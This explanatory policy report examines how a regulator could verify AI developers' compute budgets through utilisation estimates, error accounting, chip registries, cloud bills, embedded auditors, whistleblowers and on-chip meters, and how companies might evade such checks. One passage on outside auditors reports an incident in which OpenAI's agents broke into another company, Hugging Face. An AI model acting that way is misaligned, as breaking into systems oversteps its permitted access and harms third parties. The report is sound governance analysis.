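Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches while working. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, which gives the same working speed as in the earlier examples. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so if the chips work all year, they do

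100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

If they spend 15 percent of the year serving customers and 5 percent idle, about 1.01 × 10^27 FLOP is left for R&D. This is one percent above the developer's new allowance, too small a difference to prove that the developer exceeded it.

Inspectors can count chips and look up their peak speed, but utilisation is less certain. If it was really 35 or 45 percent, the year's total would change by about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

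For a large company, the biggest uncertainty is how much compute went to serving customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips for about 21 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If a company with that many chips used 5 percent of its total compute for research but reported it as serving customers, it would hide about 10^27 FLOP, the entire yearly allowance in the main example.

A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to use separate data centres for research and for customers. AI Futures Project's Plan A is stricter and would modify chips so that they could do only inference. Either rule would make it harder for companies to move chips between uses as demand changed.

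The check works best for small developers. A developer with fewer than about 31,000 of these chips and no rented ones couldn't use 10^27 FLOP in a year even at peak speed. If it also had no saved or purchased units, the regulator would know without seeing any job records that it had stayed within its allowance.

### How errors build up

Suppose the regulator can measure use to within 5 percent. For the 100,000 chips working all year, the error could be about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the European threshold. If allowance expires every year, the developer can gain at most that much annually. If the developer can save allowance, any use the regulator misses stays in its account as extra units.

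With full carry-over, a yearly error of e grows to n × e after n years if it always runs the same way. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical total is only √n × e:

| | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the same direction | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Independent each year | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

Savings are also a small difference between two large numbers. If a developer uses 95 percent of an allowance of 10^27 FLOP, it saves 5 × 10^25. A 5 percent error in measuring its use is almost as large, so a regulator could measure use fairly accurately and still be unsure whether the developer had saved much.

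A company could deliberately under-report by almost 5 percent every year and still pass each annual check. The auditor should therefore also add up the differences between the reports and the independent estimates over several years. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the errors in five annual reports would all favour the company by chance only once in 32 times.

Even that test can miss a shared mistake. If both the company and the inspector assume 40 percent utilisation when the chips really reach 42, their figures will agree and both will be about 5 percent too low.

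Decay limits how much error can build up in the balance. If half the balance carries over each year, even an error that recurs in the same direction can add no more than one year's error to the opening balance. Expiry dates are less effective if developers use their oldest units first, because a developer can use an extra unit before it expires and save a newer one in its place.

The regulator could also hold back the uncertain part of a balance. If a developer appeared to have saved 5 × 10^26 FLOP over five years, it could use 1.8 × 10^26 immediately and the rest after a detailed audit. This would protect against the larger error in the table, but it would delay honest developers that wanted to use their savings.

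### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, deals with a similar problem. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 300 and ships out 280. It should have 520. If inspectors measure only 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause could be measurement error, material stuck in the equipment or theft, and the inspectors have to judge whether error alone could explain the gap. The next period starts from the measured 517 kilograms, not from the 520 in the records.

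A regulator can't check a compute balance by physical measurement, because used computation leaves nothing to measure. A chip that trained models all year looks much like one that sat idle. The developer may still have a finished model, but the regulator can't tell from it how many failed runs came before. The regulator therefore has to calculate the closing balance from the same records it wants to check, so the difference between the recorded and calculated balances would always be zero.

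The method works better for the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a registry that tracks each chip from factory to disposal, and compares it to nuclear accounting. If a company had 100,000 chips, received 20,000 and scrapped 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they found 112,000, the missing 3,000 could do about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year, or almost four units in the sample account.

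Ansari notes that the IAEA also uses surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. He argues that AI monitoring hardware should likewise be designed to reveal tampering, since no device can be completely secure against a government that has it in its own laboratory.

### What inspectors could use now

Compute inspectors would also need several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 |
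|---|---|---|---|
| Company job records | Which chips did which job, and when | Missing or mislabelled jobs | Usable, but needs outside checks |
| Cloud bills | How many chip-hours a customer bought | Chips the developer owns | Ready |
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | What the chips do | Near-term |
| Embedded auditors | Whether records match the company's systems | Anything outside their access | Early trials |
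| Whistleblowers | Hidden or mislabelled work | The exact total | Usable, but needs legal protection |
| On-chip meters | How many operations each chip did | The purpose of those operations | Needs research |

Much of this evidence is commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute monitoring could leak companies' strategic information. A reservation, for example, would reveal that a developer was about to start a large run and roughly how large. The regulator could keep individual accounts confidential and publish only industry totals, after a delay.

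### Job records and cloud bills

Company records are the most detailed evidence, but inspectors can't rely on them alone. Ansari wrote in April that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all depended on compute figures that companies reported themselves. None had set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could then repeat a randomly chosen part of the run and check that the result matches the next saved copy. This would show that the recorded work took place, but not that the developer did no other work. Ansari thinks the method needs more research before regulators can use it.

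Cloud bills are harder to falsify because they come from another company. Providers already record chip-hours, chip type, power use and network use. As noted earlier, they can check a customer's total without learning its technical secrets, so the risk to confidentiality is fairly low.

A developer could spread its work among several providers, though. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, an older language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Splitting jobs is less useful under a budget than under a threshold, because the regulator can count all the jobs against one account. To prevent that, the developer would have to hide that the providers' customers were related, as with the split companies described earlier.

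Providers can use software to recognise training from patterns in power, network and chip use. In one set of tests, the software was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody had systematically tested it on workloads disguised as something else.

Electricity meters are a rougher check. An inspector could notice that a supposedly idle data centre was using a lot of power, but climate simulations and other scientific work can produce a similar pattern. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors relying on power data would mistake other work for AI training.

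### Chip registries and hidden sites

An inspector who relies on a chip count has to know that no chips are missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI's separate search for large data centres located sites holding only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

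Satellites can usually find a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is unusually large. A site a tenth of that size can have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100-equivalents can fit in a shipping container. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

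At the speed assumed earlier, the smaller site could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, an eighth of the allowance in the main example. The larger one could do more than the whole allowance. A government might be able to hide such a site, but an American company would also have to hide it from its investors, accountants and many of its staff.

Koopmanschap and Barten also compare the checks in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would register where chips are, but only five would require reports of how much compute developers use. A regulator needs both the register and the reports to check how much compute a developer has banked.

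The United States may soon require makers of advanced AI chips to track where the chips are under the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop chip smuggling to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders approved including the act in the annual defence bill in early December, but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking is feasible. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to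 use its own tracking technology.

The Chip Security Act would be of limited use for a compute budget. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so the act wouldn't count chips in American data centres. Rehman also objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which a company might be able to predict. An inspector counting chips for a compute account should arrive at short notice and visit related sites on the same day, so that a company can't move chips between them.

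### Auditors inside companies

An embedded auditor could check whether a company's job records match its purchases, its data-centre contracts and what its engineers say. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk.

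Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and says evaluators will have deep access to information Anthropic can't publish. A compute auditor could likewise see the full job records and publish only whether the account was correct. But the auditor would need at least the customers' bills to check how much inference was external.

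OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, including source code, training data and saved copies of models. Their tasks are to examine model behaviour and safeguards, not to audit compute use.

Their access may also be too limited for such an audit. Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. To uncover a hidden cluster of chips, an auditor would need to speak to people the company had not chosen.

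Auditors also need time. Three outside researchers investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

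Adding up job records is simpler than working out why an AI agent misbehaved, and ordinary software could do most of the adding. Auditors would need to spend more of their time checking a sample of the job labels, such as whether a job listed as customer service had a real customer.

### Whistleblowers

Employees could reveal a secret cluster or a research project disguised as customer service. AI Futures Project thinks interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies divide their compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. A large training run involves many people, and a company would have to trust all of them to stay quiet.

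Whistleblowers are much less likely to catch a small, steady error. An engineer may know that the company hid a run but not that its utilisation figure was two percentage points too low. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites have fewer employees who might report them.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that Congress pass whistleblower protections. For a compute account, those protections should cover confidential reports to the regulator. Employees could then report a false balance without revealing the company's technical secrets to the press or competitors.

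### Measuring in hardware

Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but they are meant to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against someone determined to change the count.

One proposed design resembles the compute account itself. Small circuits on each chip would hold a usage allowance and deduct from it as the chip worked. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop working properly until it received a new licence. Even 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

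The regulator would have to divide a company's balance among thousands of chips and adjust the shares when a chip failed or moved to another job. The counters would record the total number of operations but not whether they were for research or for serving customers, so the regulator would still have to work out how many to deduct from the balance.

Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be built into enough chips. If companies had started in 2026, it would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Until then, developers could do a great deal of unmetered training on older chips.

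Recording a cluster's network traffic is another way to collect evidence of compute use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require a processor both sides trust. Inspectors would still need to match that evidence to the developer's reported jobs. AI Futures Project warns that badly designed network monitoring could expose customers' private data, though technical safeguards may reduce that risk.

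AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors and government enforcement to be enough for rules within one country. An international agreement would need stronger hardware checks, because a government could help its companies tamper with equipment or hide chips. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that government and industry jointly test these checks and build a fully verifiable data centre. Inspectors there could compare the account with a known amount of computing, which would give the regulator a measured error rate to replace the 5 percent assumed here.
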